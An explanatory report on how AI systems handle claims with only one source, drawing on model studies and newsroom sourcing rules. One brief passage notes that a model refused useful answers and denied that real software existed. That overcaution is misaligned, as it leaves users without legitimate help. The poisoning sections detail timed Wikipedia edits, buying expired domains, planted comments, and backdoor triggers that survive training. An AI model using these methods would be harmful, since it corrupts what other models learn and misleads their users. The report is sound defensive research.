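A model that has worked out which pages are copies still has to tell the user when a claim rests on one source. Suppose a user asks about Lillian Mountweazel. To reply that only one encyclopedia mentions this photographer, a model has to identify that encyclopedia as the source of its information, find that nothing else supports it, and change its answer accordingly. If it fails at any step, it presents the claim as ordinary fact.

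### Remembering where a fact came from

A model that answers from its weights usually can't name its source, because pretraining rarely stores the link between a claim and its source. Training rewards the model for predicting a document's words, and developers usually remove the web address beforehand, so storing the source does little to improve the model's predictions. The link probably survives best when other texts repeat it, as articles about *dord* do when they name Webster's.

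Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to store the link by adding an identifier to each training document. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with identifiers made from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, so every fact was a lone claim. The experiment had three stages:

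1. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, trained on all the documents with their identifiers.
2. It then trained on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the right identifier.
3. The researchers asked it questions about the other half. Their software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model couldn't invent a source.

Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to single facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But this lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single identifier at the end did less damage, and worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document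 before naming it.

To learn the link, the model also needed to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders. Spreading a fact across several documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't show a model that a claim has only one source. Khalifa and colleagues left facts with several sources to future work, so their model learned to name one document and wasn't trained to count others. They suggest saving money by adding identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues' later models read domain names and could use them as clues, but weren't trained to predict them.

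### Noticing that nothing else supports a claim

A system with search can name its source more easily, because search results usually include each page's address. But to find out whether any other source makes the same claim, it has to keep searching after it has found an answer.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models say that a claim rests on one source. They built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions that a model could answer only by searching. Several independent articles supported each true answer. The researchers then repeated the questions with one false article at the top of the first search results. Its claims typically appeared nowhere else, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds to find that out.

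| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 searched or opened articles about as often with the false article (6.61 times per question) as without it (6.45). The models also stayed highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the group was small.

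The false article wasn't strictly a lone claim, because other articles contradicted it. That should have made it easier to catch than an entry like Mountweazel's, where further searching turns up nothing. The experiment tested only the top position, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the article's rank and how much from its content. The models also had a simple prompt with no instruction to check what they found against other sources, and newer models may search more carefully.

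A model without search can still detect that a term is unfamiliar. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a response as a failure if it elaborated on the invented term.

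Six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers also tried adding a warning, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-5, found a much larger benefit from a similar prompt.

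| Model | Failures without a warning | Failures with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but better with the warning. It could evidently detect a problem with most of the invented terms, but it normally accepted the patient's case as written. Making the models' output deterministic didn't significantly improve the results, so the failures weren't just due to random sampling.

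Every case in the study contained something made up, so the study can't show how often the warning would make a model question a test that is rare but real. This matters for lone claims in specialist journals, which often use terms a model has hardly seen.

### Declining to answer from one bad source

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models act on what they know about sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the styles of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling texts of unknown origin. In one example, a Britannica-style article puts a disability institute's annual budget at $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

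The test has three tasks. In each, the model also receives irrelevant web pages and an instruction to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The only document with an answer comes from 4chan, the fan fiction site or an unknown source. The model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving contradictions.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
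- **Active filtering.** The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a different fact. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable document, if any, was written in Britannica's style.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
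| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When the only source was a dubious one, most models repeated its claims nearly every time, although all of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked. The lowest failure rate was 37.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4chan as the source. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families did no better than smaller ones.

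As the first two columns show, o3 repeated the fan fiction figure almost every time when it was the only one available, but chose it or otherwise failed only 2.8% of the time when Britannica gave a different one. A model that ignored where the figures came from would have been wrong about half the time, so o3 did take account of the sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying information from their context.

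A model also has an easier task when documents contradict each other. It only has to prefer one source to another, and even a slight preference is enough for it to pick the right figure and copy it. With one document, the model has to decide that the source isn't good enough on its own, then give an answer that no document contains. This may be why a model can rank sources sensibly and still accept a claim from the worst of them.

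Reasoning before answering helped a great deal with contradictions. The four models at the bottom of the table all reason, and none failed more than 6.7% of the time on that task. Reasoning made much less difference to summaries, and only Gemini did noticeably better with a single source. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that Gemini often identified a source as unreliable early in its reasoning but did not apply that judgement later. In one case it noted that it should use a grant programme from a fan fiction story only "if corroborated elsewhere". No other source mentioned the programme, but the summary named it and said that the agency "may administer" such grants. The word "may" was the only sign of doubt, and a reader could not tell from it that the programme came from a story.

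The opposite failure occurred with real news articles. The researchers paired Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserted an invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini failed to give Reuters' version 24% of the time, mostly by answering "I don't know". When the researchers asked it to elaborate, it usually identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

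The test is less informative about lone claims from trusted sources. It never gave a model a Britannica article as the only source. In that case, "I don't know" would usually be too cautious, and a better reply would give the budget and name the encyclopedia. The question tasks also told models to write only the answer, so they could flag a claim only by declining to answer. But a model that repeats a budget from fan fiction without flagging it will presumably do the same with one from Britannica.

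### Newer models

Later tests suggest that models still don't reliably act on their judgments of sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports tests of six models on sources that contained impossible statistics. When the researchers showed the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models criticised every claim. But when asked which of several sources they would rely on most, the models chose the one with the impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for a minimal version of the same source. The precise numbers made the source more persuasive to the models, even though they were impossible.

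Models from different companies can also behave very differently. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested models with planted search results that recommended invented add-ons for AI agents. Claude accepted none of 18, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main version of the attack, three planted pages agreed, so the claims looked corroborated.

Claude's score partly reflects a general reluctance. On ten questions about add-ons for an agent called OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer even when all the search results were real, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons existed. This problem did not appear in 11 smaller checks on other software. A model that distrusts whatever it hasn't heard of will catch fabrications, but it will also reject true reports of new discoveries, such as the 1939 report of a living coelacanth.

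### What a citation leaves out

Search assistants usually attach links to their sentences, as do research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. A link shows where a claim came from, but not whether it appears anywhere else. If an assistant wrote "Mountweazel photographed rural mailboxes" and linked to the encyclopedia, the citation would be accurate. To show that the claim rests on one source, the assistant would have to add that it found no other work that mentions the photographer.

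*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine such systems in August 2025 with 303 questions, splitting every answer into statements and checking them against the sources. The published averages don't show how many cited statements have exactly one link, but they do limit how many statements can have more than one. For example, if a system averages 0.4 links per statement, at most 20% of its statements can have two or more. The table applies this calculation to six of the systems. An overconfident answer is one that takes a single side of a debate in a strongly confident tone.

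| System | Links per statement | Most statements that could have two or more links | Statements its sources don't support | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | about 70% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | about 40% | 74.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 search | 0.4 | about 20% | 58.9% | 16.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | about 15% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | about 10% | 97.5% | 5.6% |
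| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | about 10% | 53.6% | 11.2% |

For at least four of these systems, then, the great majority of statements had one link or none. The answers as a whole can still look well sourced. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited an average of about 7 to 20 different sources per question, depending on the system and topic. Twenty links under an answer may each support a different sentence.

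One of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' measures rewards answers that rest each claim on one source. *Source necessity* is the share of an answer's listed sources that are needed to support all its supported statements. GPT-5 deep research scored 87.5%, which the audit rates as acceptable. If an assistant listed two independent pages for every statement, and both pages in each pair supported the same statements, it would score only 50%. The measure lowers the scores of assistants that pad their source lists, but it also lowers the scores of those that corroborate their claims.

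Readers can't reliably tell whether a claim rests on one source by counting its links. A claim with one link may draw on several sources. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent reported that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited one page. The percentage wasn't on that page. The paper traces it to a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the agent had read but did not cite. Conversely, three links may lead to three copies of one wire story.

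The links may not support the claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that citation accuracy ranged from 31% to 79% across the systems in the table. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a different test with higher figures, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But an assistant could score 100% on either test without ever mentioning that a claim has only one source.

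Other audits focus on page quality. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 3,996 cited sources on qualities such as accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. A lone claim in a major encyclopedia would probably score well on all of these.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, come closer to what flagging requires. They address answers that cite a supporting page but leave out a relationship that would change how readers see it, such as the fact that a product's seller wrote the review. Their procedure checks whether there is evidence of the relationship, whether the answer used the claim, whether the relationship matters, and whether the answer disclosed it. Each check can return yes, no or unknown, and missing evidence does not count as proof of independence. So far they have tested the procedure only on artificial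 records, where their software handled all 81 combinations of results correctly.

### Whether hedging follows the evidence

An answer could also signal a lone claim by sounding less certain when fewer independent sources agree. The DeepTRACE figures show little evidence of this. Copilot never gave an overconfident answer, though its sources failed to support 90% of its statements. GPT-5 deep research had by far the best support and was overconfident 15% of the time. The comparison is rough because the overconfidence scores cover only the debate questions and measure balance as well as confidence.

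In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, some hedging was unnecessary. After ten searches and readings, o1 answered a question about computing prices by saying the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

Models that become more certain with more reports often ignore whether the reports are independent. Metales and colleagues let Phi-4 answer "Unsure" about false claims, and it did so 68% of the time after one report but 4% after three copies of it. Listing each report's original source, without saying how to use that information, had about the same effect on Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explicit note that all the reports were one wire story. When the models had to answer true or false, Phi-4 accepted 88% of the copied claims and Gemini accepted 1%.

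In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to adjust their confidence as evidence arrived. For each set of evidence, such as part of a patient's record, they measured how often a model answered correctly and trained its stated probability to match. This reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60%. The models' confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much.

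This kind of training could make hedging far more informative, but hedging wouldn't replace a statement about sources. A lone claim, such as an obscure painter's date of birth, can deserve 98% confidence, so a well-calibrated model would sound almost certain about it. A reader who wanted to check the date would still need to know that no other source gives it.

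## False claims planted on trusted sites

Anyone who can get a false statement into a source can easily mislead readers who aren't told that the claim rests on that source alone. In one well-documented case, a medical researcher invented an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had the idea of inventing a disease while teaching students where language models' training data comes from. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies that haven't been peer-reviewed. The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids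 in people who spent too long in the blue light of screens.

The papers were full of signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". His university and its city do not exist. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Galactic Triad as a funder, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The condition's name should also have made a doctor suspicious, because only psychiatry uses the ending "-mania".

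In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

People repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. They published the results as *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. One sentence in the article describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites one of the two preprints. The claim fitted the doctors' data, in which patients with mild dark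 circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers who cite such papers let AI tools compile their references without reading them.

*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. In the sixteen months before the retraction, the article was probably more effective than the preprints at getting the claim into training data. It had real authors, real patients and no jokes, so a filter that caught the preprints' joke about the Galactic Triad would have let it through. The retraction can't remove the sentence from training corpora that developers had already collected.

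### Search or training

The dates suggest that the chatbots' first answers came from live search. The first blog post went up on 16 March 2024, the first preprint on 26 April and the second on 6 May. Training takes far too long for a model answering in April to have learned about the disease from a preprint posted that month, but a search engine can find a new page within days. The blog posts alone may have been enough for some of the April answers, and the second preprint, which *Cureus* cited, was not online yet.

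This limits what we can learn from the experiment about training, which Osmanovic Thunström had set out to trace. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025 to somebody with itchy eyes and pink eyelids. By then, newer models could have been trained on the pages, or the chatbot could have looked them up. Only a test with search switched off would distinguish between the two.

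The later corrections are ambiguous in the same way. Several chatbots began to answer correctly after *Nature*'s report, but by then a search for "bixonimania" returned news articles about a hoax. It was no longer a lone claim, because many sources now denied it. A chatbot that answers correctly today may be no better than its predecessor at judging a disease that only one team has described, so a fair test would need a new invented disease.

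The team also had no comparison group, such as a second fake disease that appeared only in blog posts, so we can't tell whether the preprint server's standing made any difference. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* quotes the researcher Omar as saying that models hallucinate more when a text "looks professional and written as a doctor writes". His claim fits the results with hospital discharge summaries, but the preprints looked professional only in parts.

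It takes far less text to mislead a model through search than through training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack on retrieval systems that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Search can bring those documents into the context when the model is answering that question, whereas training mixes them with everything else in the corpus. But an error that comes from search ends when somebody takes the page down, while an error in the weights lasts as long as the model is in use.

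### Why a brief edit to Wikipedia can last

*Data poisoning* means placing text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change what a model learns. A false edit to Wikipedia can end up in training data even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month for the English edition. If a false edit is up when the snapshot reaches an article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

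Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia's snapshot process goes through articles in a predictable order, so someone could time an edit to land shortly before an article is saved. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of edit history to estimate how often such an edit would get in. It would fail if it came after the article was saved, or so early that an editor removed it first. They could predict when an article would be saved to within about an hour on average, and about 32% of the edits that editors undid had lasted longer than an hour. From this, they estimated that at least 6.5% of such edits would end up in the snapshot.

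This result is usually quoted as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could modify that much in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But those limits hardly matter to someone planting one claim. In that case, the figure is more useful as a probability. A single well-timed false edit would have about a one-in-fifteen chance of entering the snapshot, or more if the person kept trying.

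Of 35 Wikipedia editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions have shorter and more regular snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

The same study found that a trusted web address can pass to a new owner. Some image collections contain only captions and web addresses, and users download the pictures later. If a website's registration has lapsed in the meantime, its new owner can put anything at the old address. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in two large collections. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. A web address is therefore good evidence of a document's source only if the address has not changed owners.

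Six of the ten image collections in the study now publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so users can detect if one has been swapped. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem before the study came out.

### How many documents it takes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined the 6.5% estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an open training corpus. They calculated that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus, then tested whether poisoning 0.1% would be enough to affect a finished chatbot.

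The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, and then gave the models ordinary post-training. Three of the four attacks used a *trigger*, a string of characters that sets off a hidden behaviour. One trigger made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The first two still worked after post-training, but the third had no measurable effect on safety. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts, and its effect clearly persisted even when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

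An attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training corpus is, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Expressing that number as a percentage of the corpus can therefore make bigger corpora seem safer than they are. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish, and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

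The same pattern appears in finetuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 finetuning runs that varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the hidden behaviour, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Larger models may need fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned finetuning data.

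I would expect the constant count to break down at some point, though, if the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured applies here too.

In Souly and colleagues' largest run, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, more than the 42-billion-token learnability threshold assumed earlier. In a separate experiment, they found that a trigger slowly weakened when training continued on only clean text. The result is solid for runs of up to 260 billion tokens, but the longest current runs are far longer.

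Theory only partly explains why the share matters so little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. If the neuron can only add up its inputs, the poisoned examples tilt its weights by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input then moves a distance α along that tilt, so the effect of the attack depends on πα². If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, it turns into a detector for the trigger, and the effect depends on πα⁴:

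- without feature learning, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2)
- with feature learning, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/4)

When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must therefore be 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. This makes small shares much more dangerous than older estimates implied. But if the trigger's strength stays fixed, the effect still shrinks with the share in both cases, so the analysis doesn't fully explain why a constant number of documents is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single poisoned example can be enough for some simple models.

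The share of poisoned training data does affect a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as that share grows. If the model responds smoothly to the poison, the damage should be proportional to the square of the share, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the damage grew as a power of the share that was not a whole number. They show that this can happen when a few rare examples carry much of the information, and that the exponent then depends on how much data there is relative to the size of the problem. For one choice of how rare those examples are, ten times the poison does about 5 times the damage in one data regime and 32 times in the other.

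One false encyclopedia entry does almost no damage to the model as a whole under any of these exponents, so a developer who checks only general quality would not notice it.

### Planting a trigger and planting a belief

A planted false belief usually has to compete with plenty of other text on the same subject, unlike a trigger, which is a string the attacker picks because ordinary text doesn't contain it. The fourth attack by Zhang and colleagues used no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for all users. It covered 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, and for the facts the planted answer was always wrong. After post-training, the output of one model with 7 billion weights included the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Across the test questions, the poisoned models' answers were consistently biased towards the planted ones.

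The test counted a success whenever the model assigned a higher probability to the planted sentence than to its opposite, which is easier to achieve than getting a model to state the falsehood. The attack also used a lot of text. If the poisoned tokens were split equally among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues' entire trigger. A million is at the bottom of the range in which beliefs emerged in Slocum and colleagues' synthetic document finetuning. But Zhang and colleagues did not try smaller amounts for beliefs, so less might have worked.

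Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did vary the amount. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company on new questions. They report the poison as a share of the training text. Since each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, we can convert the shares into amounts:

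| Weights in the model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Equal amounts of poison had similar effects even when the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. At an equal share of 0.01%, the effect was almost twice as large in the bigger model, which had seen eleven times as much poison. So the amount seems to matter more than the share for beliefs as well, at least for opinions about companies. Ordinary text rarely ranks Boeing and Airbus explicitly, so the poison may have had little to compete with.

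Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. The rise shrank from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the model with 1.3 billion weights, and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest model. In the largest model, no effect remained when the planted text was plain prose without labels marking questions and answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the lasting effects that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two studies used different post-training and different planted claims, but neither isolates the cause.

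An invented term such as *bixonimania* is more like a trigger than a claim about the size of Texas because, as with *esquivalience*, nothing competes with the planted definition when a question uses the word. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to teach a model the definition, roughly as many as true facts needed in the exposure experiments. To make a model believe that Texas is smaller than California, an attacker would have to outweigh everything the corpus contains about the two states. The easiest falsehoods to plant are therefore lone claims, which no other source has reason to deny.

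### Comment sections and encyclopedias

Planted text has no effect on training if developers filter it out first. Graf and colleagues measured how much gets through when it is planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, rather than posting on real sites, then ran the pages through the tools that prepare data for OLMo 3, an open model.

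| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

An attacker who could comment everywhere would reach about twice as many documents as the corpus has Wikipedia articles, which make up only 0.067% of its documents. The estimate does not account for the many sites that block automated comments, and other developers may filter differently. Attackers can't use advertisements this way because the text of an advertisement never reaches the stored copy of the page.

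The filters judge whole pages. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and the researchers found no significant difference. A stranger's comment therefore benefits from the quality of the article above it. If a developer puts each document's web address in front of its text, the comment will also appear under the address of the newspaper or journal that published the article.

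Having a language model rewrite the pages before training removed most of the signal from gibberish and other unnatural text, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

In a rough comparison, a comment planted in an open site's comment section has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data, while a well-timed Wikipedia edit has a 6.5% chance of reaching the snapshot. The edit is only slightly more likely to survive, but it gains much more from repetition. If a training recipe repeats Wikipedia six times as often as ordinary web pages, the edit gets about ten times as much exposure as the comment on average. An edit that nobody notices will also appear in every later snapshot.

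These poisoning experiments don't show whether prestige adds anything beyond that, because none of them changed the apparent source of the planted text while keeping its amount the same. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on source labels and style, which mostly found modest effects or none. The effect of prestige is probably minor compared with that of a tenfold difference in exposure.

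A source's prestige matters more outside training, both to models that read search results and to people. The doctors who cited the bixonimania preprint would hardly have cited a comment under a news article, and their citation put the claim in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Defences and what they miss

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to save the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be saved. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The other is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

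Both estimates are based on edits that somebody undid, so they don't account for false statements that look right, such as a wrong date of birth in the article on an obscure painter, which may stay up for years. Someone planting a lone claim would presumably choose that kind of statement. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could pick quiet articles or languages with few moderators.

The digital fingerprints for image collections have a different drawback. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A fingerprint also proves only that a file has not changed, so it would not have caught the false claims in the bixonimania preprints, which were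 there when the preprints were first posted.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare snapshots of a page to see what strangers have added. They haven't measured how well any of this works. In their tests, software that removes duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

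Developers could at least find out how vulnerable their models are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they insert harmless triggers into large training runs, in different amounts, and check at the end which ones the model learned. They could test beliefs the same way by planting invented facts, as in the Mountweazel trap. For example, a developer could give one fictional photographer a single encyclopedia entry and another photographer fifty, then ask the finished model about both.

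The most direct defence would be to trust a statement only when it appears on several websites. Carlini and colleagues mention this idea for pictures and captions and leave the details to future work. For text, it would let in some false claims or keep out some true ones, depending on the filter. One that only counted websites would have accepted bixonimania by the end of 2024, when the disease had appeared on a blog, a preprint server and a journal's site. Requiring independent evidence would have kept bixonimania out of the training data, but it would also have kept out the living coelacanth until the second specimen turned up in 1952.

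## How fact-checkers treat a claim with one source

Most newsrooms and fact-checking organisations ask for at least two sources in the cases that worry them most, but they allow exceptions. The requirement keeps many hoaxes out of print, but an editor who always waited for a second source would have ignored the living coelacanth for almost fourteen years.

### When one source is enough

The International Fact-Checking Network certifies fact-checking organisations that meet 31 criteria. Its *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless one source "is the only source relevant on the topic". For instance, if a politician misstates how a senator voted, a fact-checker can rely on the official roll call alone, because any other source would only repeat it.

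This exception doesn't cover every lone claim. Only one encyclopedia mentions Lillian Mountweazel, but a fact-checker would also have to search Ohio birth records and photography archives for evidence that such a photographer existed, and would find none.

The criterion requires sources to be named but not independent, so two newspapers that ran the same wire story would technically satisfy it. Another criterion partly makes up for this by requiring fact-checkers to use the best primary sources they can get and to explain any use of secondary ones. Anyone who traces the two newspaper articles back to their origin should notice that both came from the same wire story.

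News agencies are strictest about anonymous sources. In its handbook as of 2011, Reuters ranked its own journalists at the scene as the best source, named sources next, and unnamed sources last. It normally wanted two or three sources for information from unnamed sources. To run a story from a single unnamed source, a reporter needed a supervisor's approval, and the source had to be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official spokesperson. The supervisor also considered the track records of the source and the reporter. Reuters' later *Standards & Values* still allows stories from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge.

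For Reuters, even a source with a good record must therefore have been in a position to know. The 2011 handbook gives the example of a foreign minister, who is an authority on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. These rules concern human informants, but if we apply the same test to published works, Smith's letter passes because Smith had examined the fish. Most entries in even a good encyclopedia fail because their writers learned the facts from somebody else.

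The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) requires more than one source for anonymous material, except in rare cases when an authoritative figure gives information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". The 2006 statement already had a similar exception.

I'm less convinced by detail. It is good evidence when only an insider could have supplied it and the reporter can check some of it. Otherwise it is easy to make up, as the Mountweazel entry shows.

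When the source has a name, the agencies rely more on attribution. The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* requires reporters to attribute any disputable fact they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves, in the same sentence that states it. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. If they pick up an unconfirmed report from a rival, the 2011 handbook tells them to name the rival and make clear that they tried to confirm it. In this report's terms, these are rules for flagging, which let an agency publish a lone claim immediately while showing readers what it rests on.

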